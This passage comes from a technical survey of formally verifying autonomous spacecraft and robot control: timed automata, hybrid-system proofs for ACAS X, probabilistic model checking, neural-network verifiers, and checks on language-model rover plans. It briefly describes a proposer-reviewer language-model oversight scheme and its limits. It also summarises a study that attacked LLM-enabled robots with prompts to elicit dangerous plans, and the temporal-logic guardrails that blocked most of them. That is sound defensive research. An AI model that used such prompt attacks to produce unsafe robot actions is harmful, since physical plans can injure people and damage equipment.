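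A checker could prove in this way that the program never transmits a command without approval. It might first find a run in which the proposer changes a command after the reviewer approves it but before the program transmits it. The program can prevent this by storing the approved text and transmitting exactly that. The liveness property that the team eventually transmits a command or gives up would fail at first, because the two models could keep revising and rejecting forever. Limiting the number of attempts would fix this.

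The proof assumes that every message passes through the program, that the program identifies each sender correctly, and that neither language model has another route to the transmitter. It treats approval as just another message, so it does not show that the reviewer was right to approve. If the proposer and reviewer are copies of the same language model, they may well overlook the same mistake. In the logic of strategy, `<reviewer> G not transmitted` is true because the reviewer can block every command whatever the proposer does. The formula does not establish whether the reviewer will block the dangerous commands, which depends on the language model itself.

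## Checking timing, motion and probability

A list of separate states is enough for a rule about order, such as never running the heater and the radio together. It doesn't work well for a deadline, an aircraft's path or a failure with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Engineers can round such quantities, as NASA's developers did when they reduced sensor readings to low, medium and high. But coarse rounding can hide an error and fine rounding causes state explosion, so other methods work with the numbers directly.

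| The requirement depends on | Suitable method | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines and durations | Model checking of timed automata | The requirement holds for every timing the model allows |
| Continuous motion | Proof about a hybrid system | The requirement holds on every path the equations allow |
| Failure rates | Probabilistic model checking | The probability of success, if the assumed rates are right |
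| Failure rates, in a model too large to search | Statistical model checking | An estimate of that probability |
| Unknown surroundings | Search with an SMT solver | No layout within stated limits causes a failure |

### Deadlines

A timed automaton is a state machine with real-valued clocks that all run at the same rate. A transition can reset any of the clocks to zero. A guard restricts when a transition may occur, and an invariant limits how long the machine may stay in a state.

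In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund translated a small model for Remote Agent's Planner into timed automata, which the model checker UPPAAL analyzes. In the model, a rover fetches a rock, and the clock `c` resets to zero whenever the rover changes activity.

| Activity | May end when | Must end by |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the spacecraft | any time | c = 10 |
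| Driving to the rock | c ≥ 5 | c = 20 |
| Picking up the rock | c ≥ 3 | c = 9 |
| Driving back | any time | no limit |

The researchers used UPPAAL to check whether the rover could ever have the rock. It could, and UPPAAL returned a run that serves as a plan. The rover gets the rock after 8 to 39 time units (0 + 5 + 3 at the earliest and 10 + 20 + 9 at the latest). An engineer who needs the rover to have the rock within 30 units could add a second clock, `t`, that never resets, and check `AG (t > 30 → has_rock)`. This property fails because the rover may wait for 10 units, drive for 20 and only then start picking up the rock.

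A clock has infinitely many possible values, so a checker cannot try them one by one. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, showed that it can group the values into a finite number of regions and check those instead. The rover model compares `c` only with whole numbers up to 20, so 7.2 and 7.3 satisfy the same guards and belong to the same region. The values of `c` fall into 42 regions: the 21 whole numbers from 0 to 20, the 20 gaps between them, and everything above 20.

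With two clocks, the checker must also track which will reach its next whole number first. If `c` is 4.3 and `t` is 12.7, `t` will, but swapping their fractional parts reverses the order. Two pairs of values therefore belong to the same region if they have the same whole-number parts, the same order of fractional parts, and the same clocks exactly on a whole number. Once a clock has passed the largest number in its guards, its exact value no longer matters. From any two points in a region, the automaton can follow the same sequences of transitions, though at slightly different moments, so the checker can treat each region as one state and search the resulting finite graph in the usual way.

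The graph can still be very large. Adding the clock `t`, which is compared with numbers up to 30, raises the count from 42 regions to 3,804. If the engineer specifies all the times in tenths of a unit, the count rises to 362,004. UPPAAL therefore handles many regions together by storing limits on the clocks and on the differences between them. For example, `c ≤ 20` and `0 ≤ t − c ≤ 10` describe every possible combination of clock values during the first drive to the rock.

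No general algorithm can decide whether every run of one timed automaton is also a run of another. Alur and Dill proved that an algorithm exists if the second automaton is deterministic, meaning that it never has a choice about how to respond to an event. Akhavan, Bensalem and colleagues relied on this result for NASA's K9 rover in *Experiment on Verification of a Planetary Rover Controller*. They translated a plan into a deterministic automaton, then converted it into one that accepted exactly the incorrect executions of the plan. A model checker could then look for an incorrect execution in a simplified model of the rover's software. Each check covers one plan, and the researchers assumed that the parts they left out of the model, such as the database, work properly.

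If a planner reports that no plan can meet the time limits, engineers have no plan to inspect. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) translate the planning problem into timed automata, run a model checker and pass its result to a certificate checker. Both the translation and the certificate checker have machine-checked proofs of correctness, so engineers do not have to trust the planner or the model checker.

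### Motion

A hybrid system combines separate modes with differential equations that describe how quantities change within each mode. Suppose a spacecraft is `d` metres from a station and approaches at speed `v`. Its two modes are drifting at constant speed and braking at `b` metres per second squared until it stops. The distance `d` must never fall below zero.

One way to check this is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the craft could be in over time. If the craft starts 20 to 21 metres from the station and drifts towards it at 0.09 to 0.11 metres per second, it is 9 to 12 metres away after 100 seconds. Reachable sets rarely have simple shapes, so tools enclose them in boxes or other shapes that are easy to calculate with. The box here includes states the craft can't reach, such as being 9 metres away and moving at 0.09 metres per second, since a craft that slow would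 still be at least 11 metres away. If the enclosure never touches the station, the design is safe for the period computed. If it does touch, the design may still be safe, because the craft may be unable to reach the states where they touch.

A proof can avoid following the motion at all. Consider the distance that would remain after the craft had braked to a stop:

```
m = d − v²/(2b)
```

While the craft brakes, `d` and `v²/(2b)` both shrink at rate `v`, so `m` stays constant. If `m` is at least zero when braking starts, it stays that way, and the craft stops before it reaches the station. This makes `m ≥ 0` a differential invariant, a statement that stays true because of the rates of change. Checking a differential invariant takes only differentiation, even when nobody can solve the equations of motion.

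The software must also start braking in time. If it decides once every `T` seconds whether to brake, it may let the craft keep drifting only when `m ≥ vT`. A craft moving at 0.1 metres per second and braking at 0.001 metres per second squared needs 5 metres to stop. If the software decides every 10 seconds, the craft can drift 1 metre between decisions, so the software must brake if the craft is less than 6 metres away when it decides.

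A barrier certificate applies the same idea to a function that is at most zero in every starting state, is above zero in every unsafe state, and cannot rise above zero as the system moves. While the craft brakes, `−m` is such a function. Optimisation software can search for barrier certificates among polynomials of a chosen degree. If it finds none, the system may still be safe.

No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach an unsafe state, because a continuous quantity can hold unlimited information. For example, a level of 1/2ⁿ can represent the number n, so that halving the level adds one and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so a general algorithm is impossible for the same reason as with teams of any size. The problem is undecidable in general even for timed automata with a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause.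 Modelling a limit on a rover's total daily driving time requires such a clock. Tools therefore compute enclosures of the reachable states, check only a limited period, or require a person to supply the invariant.

### ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision-warning system whose draft specification the Washington researchers checked in 1996. ACAS X gives pilots advice such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", which it takes mainly from a table of scores that its designers computed by optimisation. The table is too large to include in a hybrid model, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out when each piece of advice is safe and then compared the table with the result. They counted advice as safe if it kept the other aircraft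 from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height approach head-on at a combined 800 feet per second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, while the other aircraft flies level. If the pilot immediately accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, until reaching that rate, gaining 100 feet takes 100/25 + 25/(2 × 8), or about 5.6 seconds. In that time, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by about 4,450 feet. With the 500-foot horizontal limit added, the advice is safe if they start more than about 4,950 feet apart.

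The researchers derived formulas of this kind for other speeds, heights and directions, and for pilots who react late. In a follow-up, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved them in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Their basic model repeats three steps any number of times:

1. ACAS X keeps its current advice or gives new advice that satisfies the formula.
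2. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration that complies.
3. Both aircraft move according to the differential equations.

The proof shows that they never come too close. It uses a version of the formula that refers to every future moment, which makes it easier to prove. The researchers also proved that this version is equivalent to one containing only arithmetic on the current positions and speeds, so a computer can check a table entry without simulating the flight.

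The 2015 comparison covered 648,591,384,375 points in the table. With a three-second reaction time, the table's advice failed the formula's check at about 15 billion points (2.3 per cent) where different advice would have passed. The remaining 97.7 per cent include points where no available advice passed, so not all of them were safe.

Many of the 15 billion points were false alarms, because the formula assumed that the pilot would follow one piece of advice forever, while the real system can change it a second later. The 2016 study therefore also accepted advice if later advice could still correct it. Between 32 million and 899 million points failed this test, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations.

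Some of the counterexamples found under the stricter rule were still serious. In one, two aircraft would have passed safely, but a "do not climb" advisory put them on course for a near-collision unless ACAS X later changed its advice. The developers had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and were already correcting it. Jeannin and colleagues turned other counterexamples into test encounters for the full system.

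They call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. They checked only the points in the ACAS X table, but the system also interpolates between them. They also assumed perfect sensors, straight horizontal courses and another aircraft with constant vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped the assumption of constant velocity by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may manoeuvre. Versions that replace the table with neural networks need other methods.

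In *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic*, Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues used two separate theorem provers to prove that the rules of the logic behind KeYmaera X are sound, which makes a false proof less likely.

### Probability

The designers of ACAS X computed their table from a Markov decision process. In such a model, each state offers one or more actions, and each action has possible outcomes with stated probabilities. The designers attached a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to each piece of advice, then calculated which action had the best expected result.

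PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the highest and lowest probability of an event in these models over every way of choosing the actions. The highest matters if the spacecraft's own software makes the choices, and the lowest matters if the choices depend on something engineers cannot control, such as the order in which tasks run.

Suppose a rover has to make 100 drives. For each one, it can cross sand in a single stretch, with a 0.3 per cent risk of getting stuck for good, or go over rocks in two stretches, with a 0.1 per cent risk on each. Let `p(k)` be its best chance of completing `k` more drives:

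```
p(0) = 1
p(k) = max(0.997, 0.999 × 0.999) × p(k−1)
```

The rocks are slightly safer, at 0.998 per drive, so the rover should always choose them. Its chance of completing the mission is then 0.999²⁰⁰, or 81.9 per cent. Always choosing sand gives the lowest probability, 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74.0 per cent. PRISM does the same calculation for models with many more states. Where a model contains loops, it repeats the calculation until the probabilities barely change.

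If the risk on each rocky stretch is really 0.2 per cent, a rover that takes the route computed from the model succeeds with probability 0.998²⁰⁰, or 67.0 per cent. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the risk for each stretch therefore puts the chance of success 15 percentage points below the prediction and makes sand the better choice.

The two routes are equally good when the risk of getting stuck on each rocky stretch is about 0.15 per cent. By the rule for failure-free tests, engineers would need about 2,000 stretches without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is lower. If they cannot collect that much evidence, they should run the model over a range of risks and report where the preferred route changes.

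Modellers cannot always assign probabilities to a person's behaviour. PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* describes an unmanned aircraft that watches a road network with an operator's help. Where the researchers knew too little about the operator to use a Markov decision process, they extended the model to a two-player game with chance events.

Probabilistic results also depend on how the model simplifies motion. Christian von Essen and Dimitra Giannakopoulou applied probabilistic model checking to a decision process based on the one behind ACAS X. Jeannin and colleagues object that this analysis relies on many of the system's assumptions, including its division of continuous flight into separate steps.

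### Estimates from random runs

If a model has too many states for PRISM, engineers can run it at random many times and count how often the requirement holds. This is statistical model checking. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the number of runs. After `n` independent runs, the chance that the observed share differs from the true probability by `ε` or more is at most `2e^(−2nε²)`. If that chance must not exceed `δ`, then:

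```
n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

For an error of one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, `ε` is 0.01 and `δ` is 0.05, so `n` is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving the error requires four times as many runs, 73,778, while raising the confidence to 99 per cent with the original error requires only 26,492. The method's great advantage is that the number of runs does not depend on the size of the model.

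The result is an estimate because the runs are a sample. Up to one such experiment in 20 may miss the true probability by more than a percentage point. Rare failures are a bigger problem, because a design that fails once in 10,000 runs has about a 16 per cent chance of completing 18,445 runs without a failure.

Random runs also need a rule for making choices. In the rover example, a simulation that tosses a coin to pick sand or rocks estimates the success rate of a rover that chooses the same way, not the best or worst possible rate.

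### Searching for a layout that makes a drone fail

Random sampling is especially weak when failure depends on an unusual arrangement of obstacles. If one layout in 10 million causes a drone to fail, testing 18,445 random layouts will almost certainly miss it. A 2026 method searches for such a layout with an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to handle arithmetic.

In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ain, Kole and colleagues model a drone that moves across a three-dimensional grid towards its destination. Under its fixed policy, the drone climbs if an obstacle blocks its next position and moves sideways if a no-fly zone does. The solver can choose the position and size of up to four obstacles and four no-fly zones, within stated ranges. It searches for a layout and a run of limited length in which the drone enters a forbidden position, exhausts its battery or fails to land at its destination.

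In one query on a grid with 100 steps along each side, the solver took 0.41 seconds to find a failure. It placed a no-fly zone across the start of the drone's normal route, and the policy led the drone into it. All 3,526 queries on this grid that allowed obstacles near the route produced a failing layout. For each of the other 3,643, which kept obstacles away from the route, the solver reported that no failing layout exists.

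A single query covers all of the about 5 × 10¹⁶ layouts of two obstacles and two no-fly zones allowed by the published ranges for the second group, far more than a sample would. But the answer holds only for those ranges and for the stated numbers of obstacles and steps. The model also leaves out speed and wind, assumes that obstacles never move and that every step uses the same amount of battery, and checks the drone's position only at grid points. The favourable answers were to be expected, because the researchers had deliberately kept the obstacles away from the route.

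Bounds can also rule out every possible case, which makes a result trivially true. The researchers list one set of ranges for all their grids, and in the second group every obstacle starts at position 40 or higher along one axis. Their smallest grid ends at position 25. Unless they rescaled the ranges, no permitted layout exists on that grid, and its 39,050 answers of "none exists" are true only because there were no layouts to check. Using the solver first to search for any permitted layout would show whether this happened.

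## Neural networks and language models in control of a spacecraft

Engineers can check a planner or an agent because somebody wrote down its rules, but a neural network has no such rules. It computes its outputs through layers of simple units called neurons, and training sets the numerical weights on the connections between them. Farrell and colleagues describe choosing between written rules and learned behaviour as a compromise, because written rules are usually easier to verify and learned behaviour usually works better on large problems.

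Engineers can read every weight in a neural network without knowing how it will respond to an untested input. But a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so they can prove properties of it if it is small enough. Large language models are far too big for such proofs, so engineers check the models' outputs instead.

### Two neurons by hand

A property of a neural network consists of a region of inputs and a region of allowed outputs. It holds if every input in the first region produces an output in the second.

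Suppose a network corrects the direction in which a satellite points. Its input `x` is the pointing error in degrees, and its output `y` is a command to turn back. It has two neurons, `a` and `b`:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 1)
y = a − b
```

The function `max(0, ...)`, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The property to prove is that `y` does not exceed 1.2 for any `x` from 0 to 2.

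The simplest method is to calculate the interval each value in the network can lie in, starting from the interval of the input. If `x` lies between 0 and 2, then `a` lies between 0 and 2, and `b` between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This doesn't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.2. However, the upper bound combines the largest `a` with the smallest `b`, and no single input produces both, since `b` is 1 when `a` is 2.

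**Exact search** splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are on or off. Here `a` equals `x`, so only the state of `b` matters. If `b` is off, `x` is at most 1 and `y` equals `x`. If `b` is on, `y` is `x − (x − 1)`, which is always 1. The output never exceeds 1, so the property holds. Each case involves only linear arithmetic, which solvers handle well, but every extra neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

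**Bound propagation** avoids most of these cases by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers, which preserves its connection to the input. For `x` from 0 to 2:

```
s(x − 1) ≤ b ≤ x/2     for any slope s from 0 to 1
```

Since `y` is `x − b`, it is at most `x − s(x − 1)`. A slope `s` of 0 gives an upper bound of 2, no better than before. A slope of 0.5 gives 1.5, and a slope of 1 gives 1, which proves the property. A verification tool adjusts such slopes automatically to find the tightest bound.

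In larger networks, even the best lines usually give somewhat loose bounds. The tool then splits the problem, either by treating one neuron's on and off states as separate cases or by dividing the input region, and computes new bounds for each part. This is called branch and bound. It ends when the tool has proved the property for every part, found an input that violates it, or run out of time.

### ACAS Xu, then and now

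The best-known early test of these methods was ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of turning advice took up about 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible pieces of advice. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

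Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. One property says that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching fast. Their solver used exact search. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

The same networks now form one of many benchmarks in an annual competition, with a limit of 116 seconds for each of this benchmark's 186 checks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed. The main track had 3,373 tasks, on networks ranging from a few hundred weights to more than 100 million.

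| Tool | Solved | Properties proved | Violations found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which came second, is a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. SuperSimple came ninth. Its developer deliberately left out branch and bound, and it still solved almost half the tasks, so a high score partly reflects how easy many of them are.

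Unlike the hardware competition, the neural-network competition does not yet require a tool to provide a certificate when it declares that a property holds. The organisers discourage mistakes by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. They also include tasks with known answers and others with well-hidden counterexamples.

Many of the tools also ignore rounding and treat networks as if they used exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues found that an input very close to the limit may break a property in one software version and satisfy it in another, so they judged all counterexamples with a single version. Engineers who verify a network for a flight computer should therefore prove a stricter property than they need, or use a tool that accounts for rounding on that computer.

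### A camera's view of Mars

For networks that classify images, most properties concern small changes to one image. The input region contains every image whose colour values each differ from the original's by at most a set amount, and the network must give all these images the same label.

Such properties are hard to prove even for tiny pictures. One of the competition's benchmarks uses networks trained specifically to make verification easier. One of these networks correctly labelled 57 per cent of a standard set of pictures 32 pixels wide. A verifier could prove that the label stayed correct for only 35 per cent of the pictures when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

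One verification benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, but only of about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. One bump on Mars would move a rover's camera thousands of times further. Long shadows, dust on the lens or an unfamiliar kind of rock can also change almost every pixel, which puts the picture outside every region that engineers have checked. To cover deep sand, for example, they would need to define a region containing every possible picture of it, and nobody knows how to do that.

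A second network that generates images can describe a more realistic region of inputs. In a benchmark about cars, this generator produces the view of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, including the distance to that vehicle. The verifier joins the generator to the network under test and checks every image the generator can produce when the five numbers stay within chosen ranges. These images vary more naturally than images made by slightly changing individual pixels. But the generator was also trained on examples, so it may never produce the image that would make the network under test fail.

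A closed-loop check analyzes the network and the spacecraft together over time, because a property of one output doesn't establish that the spacecraft stays safe. Suppose the two-neuron network acts once a second, and each command `y` reduces the pointing error by `y/2` degrees. If the error starts between 0 and 2 degrees, its largest possible value falls to 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.0625 degrees, so after six seconds the error is certainly below 0.1 degrees.

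This assumes that the network receives the true error. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 degrees, a similar calculation shows only that the error settles to within about 0.2 degrees. Engineers can measure the error limits of a gyroscope in a laboratory. For a camera and image network, they have no comparable limit that holds for everything the camera might see on Mars. A closed-loop proof therefore makes the assumption about perception explicit, as in the proof about the rover that searched for a sample tube, but someone still has to justify it.

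The competition includes closed-loop problems with two to six variables, in which a network serves as a barrier certificate and the verifier must show that it works everywhere in a stated range of positions and speeds. An image has thousands of variables, so engineers usually verify perception and control separately. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables. Its engineers verified the networks that label its sonar images and also some aspects of the closed loop. They used reachable sets computed during the mission to allow for uncertainty about the surroundings.

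### Neural networks that steer satellites

On 30 October 2025, a neural network controlled the orientation of a satellite in orbit for the first time. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report training the network in simulation and uploading it to InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite. Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the spin rate and the speeds of three reaction wheels. It then sets the torque on each wheel, which turns the satellite the opposite way.

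The network has 192 neurons in its hidden layers, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, so formal verification of some properties might be feasible. It would not be easy, because the network has more inputs and its neurons follow smooth curves instead of the two straight pieces of ReLU. The researchers relied on other evidence:

- They trained the network on many variations of the satellite, with its resistance to turning altered by up to 15 per cent and with sensor noise that they had measured in a vacuum chamber.
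- They analysed possible failures and identified a fast spin as a major danger, because it could strain the antennas and interrupt communications.
- They limited the wheels' speed and torque, had separate software switch the network off if the satellite spun too fast, and capped each experiment at 15 minutes.

This was reasonable for InnoCube because switching the network off was safe. The satellite has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. The same evidence would be too weak for a probe that loses contact with Earth when it turns away.

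The first manoeuvre brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds. The researchers then trained the network further to stay within the spin limit. On 17 December the satellite completed seven manoeuvres in a row, each in 44 to 96 seconds. The network also handled faults that were not in the simulation. The wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and one wheel repeatedly stuck at low speed, which lengthened one manoeuvre to 132 seconds.

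These results are good evidence that a controller trained in simulation can work in orbit, but they give little indication of how often it would fail. Seven successes in a row are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as one in three. The satellite also estimated its orientation only by adding up gyroscope readings, so the figures give its error relative to that estimate.

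A second network controlled the orientation of another small satellite in 2026, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026). Its engineers also flew two safety systems, one to recognise unfamiliar situations and one to intervene near set limits. Both ran in shadow mode, computing responses but unable to carry them out, so the flight tested them without their protection.

On the lunar probe CAPSTONE, Advanced Space used a neural network to design a manoeuvre and a separate onboard program to check the result. Checking one manoeuvre is much easier than proving that a network will always design good ones. Engineers can also use a separate program to check a language model's output.

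### Perseverance's drives with Claude

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes planned with Anthropic's language model Claude. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude ran on Earth and had no control over the rover during the drives.

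Human drivers normally study the terrain and mark a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover's navigation program, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints, but it uses only what is visible from the rover and can't plan far ahead. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into soft sand and never got out, so the drivers choose routes with great care.

For the demonstration, JPL's engineers gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving. Claude analysed orbital images and slopes calculated from elevation maps, and identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its waypoints. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL uses for its rovers.

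The engineers reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments.

JPL gives a slightly different impression, saying that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" and used the same imagery as they do. Anthropic's example is probably the better guide, because it is more specific and the company admits a limit of its own product. Claude produced a nearly complete draft, and people with more information corrected it.

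Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through the rover's digital twin and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables (data a spacecraft reports about itself). JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software, and Anthropic adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the way. A single simulated drive over one assumed landscape could produce all of these variables, so their number does not measure how many situations were tested.

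The reported checks were simulation and human review. Neither account mentions a formal proof, although engineers could prove several properties of such a plan.

| Part of the plan | What engineers could prove | What they would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Every command is valid and its values are within limits | The flight software carries out commands as specified |
| Order | The rover never drives with its arm extended | The rover reports the position of its arm correctly |
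| Route | The rover stays a safe distance from every mapped hazard | The map shows every hazard |
| Slope | The planned route is never too steep | The elevation map is accurate |
| Time and energy | The drive ends on time with enough charge left | The rover is never slower or hungrier for power than stated |

Suppose one segment runs ten metres due east, and a circular patch of sand two metres in radius is centred five metres north of a point six metres along the segment. The closest the line comes to the sand is 5 − 2 = 3 metres. If half the rover's width plus the largest error in its position is two metres, the rover clears the sand by at least a metre everywhere on the segment.

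AutoNav complicates such a proof because it can leave the straight line. JPL's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual routes separately. Engineers would therefore have to prove that a strip around each segment is safe and make sure that AutoNav stays inside it.

A proof based on the orbital map would not have revealed what the rover's cameras showed in the narrow corridor, which is the strongest reason to keep the human review. But the engineers estimate that Claude could halve route-planning time, and if it does, reviewing will take up a larger share of the work. A program that checks distances, slopes and command order would let people concentrate on whether the map is right.

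There is little evidence of later AI-planned drives. In *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, Loupia (2026) reported in August that the rover now drives almost entirely without direct human control and that NASA is testing an AI tool for preparing routes. AutoNav does the autonomous driving, so a long drive, such as the one in the title of Verma's (2026) *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, is not in itself evidence that a language model chose the route.

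### Checking a language model's plan with temporal logic

A finished plan without branches is a single run, so checking it against a temporal-logic formula is easy. Take the rule that the rover must not drive with its arm extended:

```
G (driving → arm_stowed)
```

Suppose a language model generates a plan for a rover to drive to a rock, extend its arm, take a measurement, drive on and then stow the arm. The checker finds that the fourth step breaks the rule that the arm must be stowed before the rover drives. The language model receives this counterexample and revises the plan so that the rover stows the arm before the second drive.

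The new plan passes if every command succeeds. If the engineers' model allows for the arm failing to stow, the checker finds another run, in which the arm sticks and the rover drives anyway. So the plan must wait for confirmation that the arm is stowed before the rover drives. A person reading the plan could easily overlook this, because the commands are in the right order.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a system of this kind in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. They attacked robots with prompts meant to make the language model produce dangerous plans. A second, protected language model turned general safety rules into temporal-logic formulas for the robot's current surroundings, and a conventional program then altered the plan to satisfy the formulas. The share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out fell from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent. Since the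 program enforces the formulas, the remaining failures probably came from wrong formulas or incorrect information about the surroundings.

*SELP* (2025), by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, translates the user's instruction into a logical formula and blocks any step that would break it while the language model is still writing the plan. The system translates the instruction several times and chooses the meaning that most of the translations share, counting differently written formulas as the same if they are equivalent. If most translations share a mistake, the system adopts it. Drones using SELP finished tasks as instructed 10.8 per cent more often than with earlier planners, and robot arms did so 20.4 per cent more often.

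In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues had language models translate both the plan and the requirement into input for a model checker. On a simplified set of planning problems, GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 96.3 per cent, a measure that is high only when a method finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms. As in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, the translations almost always had correct syntax but sometimes had the wrong meaning.

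Space missions can avoid much of this translation. Their operating rules change slowly, so engineers can write the formulas once, review them carefully and use them for every plan. Rover Markup Language has a fixed syntax, so an ordinary program can translate plans written in it. The language model then only has to propose plans, and its mistakes there are the kind the checker can catch.

### AstroForge's Solo

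Perseverance's drivers could correct Claude's plan before sending it. AstroForge, an American company that hopes to mine asteroids, intends to fly a mission without that step. The company's AI model, Solo, works on top of conventional flight software. According to Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA*, Solo monitors about 2,500 sensors, looks for anomalies and decides what the spacecraft should do next.

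Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that AstroForge plans to introduce Solo in two stages. Solo will first run in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, a probe bound for a near-Earth asteroid, while engineers stay in control. It will then control a second spacecraft, Autonomy-1, which is supposed to complete its mission without any commands from the ground after leaving its rocket.

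DeepSpace-2 has not launched yet, so Solo has not had its trial in shadow mode. Gialich announced in *We Built the Spacecraft* that AstroForge had assembled the main flight hardware and was about to test it. The company plans to launch the probe in the fourth quarter of 2026. But the probe will share a rocket with the lunar lander IM-3, which NASA's schedule lists for early 2027, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026). If Autonomy-1 still flies in 2027, AstroForge will have less than a year to learn from the trial.

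AstroForge designed DeepSpace-2 to survive the loss of any one computer, cable, sensor or actuator. According to the company, each side of the spacecraft has a radiation-resistant microcontroller for power and communications and a faster computer for demanding work such as tracking asteroids. This redundancy protects against broken hardware but not against bad decisions by the software.

Shadow mode is a sensible first step because it exposes Solo to real sensor data and unexpected events without risk to the spacecraft. If engineers compare 300 of its decisions with their own and find no serious mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that it makes such mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time in similar conditions. But conditions may differ between missions. DeepSpace-2 will visit an asteroid, whereas Autonomy-1 will operate a NASA instrument that studies the Sun. Serious faults are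 also rare, so a trial may include only a few of the decisions that matter most.

Shadow mode also can't show what Solo's decisions would have led to. Suppose a wheel overheats, and Solo proposes to switch it off while the engineers choose to slow it down. From then on, the sensors record the results of the engineers' choice, so nobody finds out whether Solo would have kept the antenna pointed at Earth with that wheel off.

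Engineers can partly fill this gap by starting a simulation from the spacecraft's actual state at each disagreement and letting Solo continue from there. Shield AI (2026) combined flight and simulation in a related way. In a 24-hour experiment, its AI pilot ran on a real satellite and planned for a group made up of that satellite and five virtual ones. Engineers can study the consequences of a bad decision about a virtual satellite, and the only loss is computer time.

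## Combining proofs, tests and monitors for approval

The evidence for a rover might consist of a proof about its planner, simulations of its driving and tests of its camera. Whoever decides on the rover's approval needs to know whether these results fit together. Engineers can connect them by writing a contract for each component that states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

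### Three components and a slope

Suppose a rover must never touch a rock, and no part of it is more than 0.8 metres from its centre. Its three components have these contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software | The lens is clean and the Sun is up | The map shows every rock to within 0.3 m |
| Planner | The map shows every rock to within 0.3 m | The route stays at least 1.2 m from every real rock |
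| Driving software | The ground slopes by at most 15 degrees | The rover's centre stays within 0.2 m of the route |

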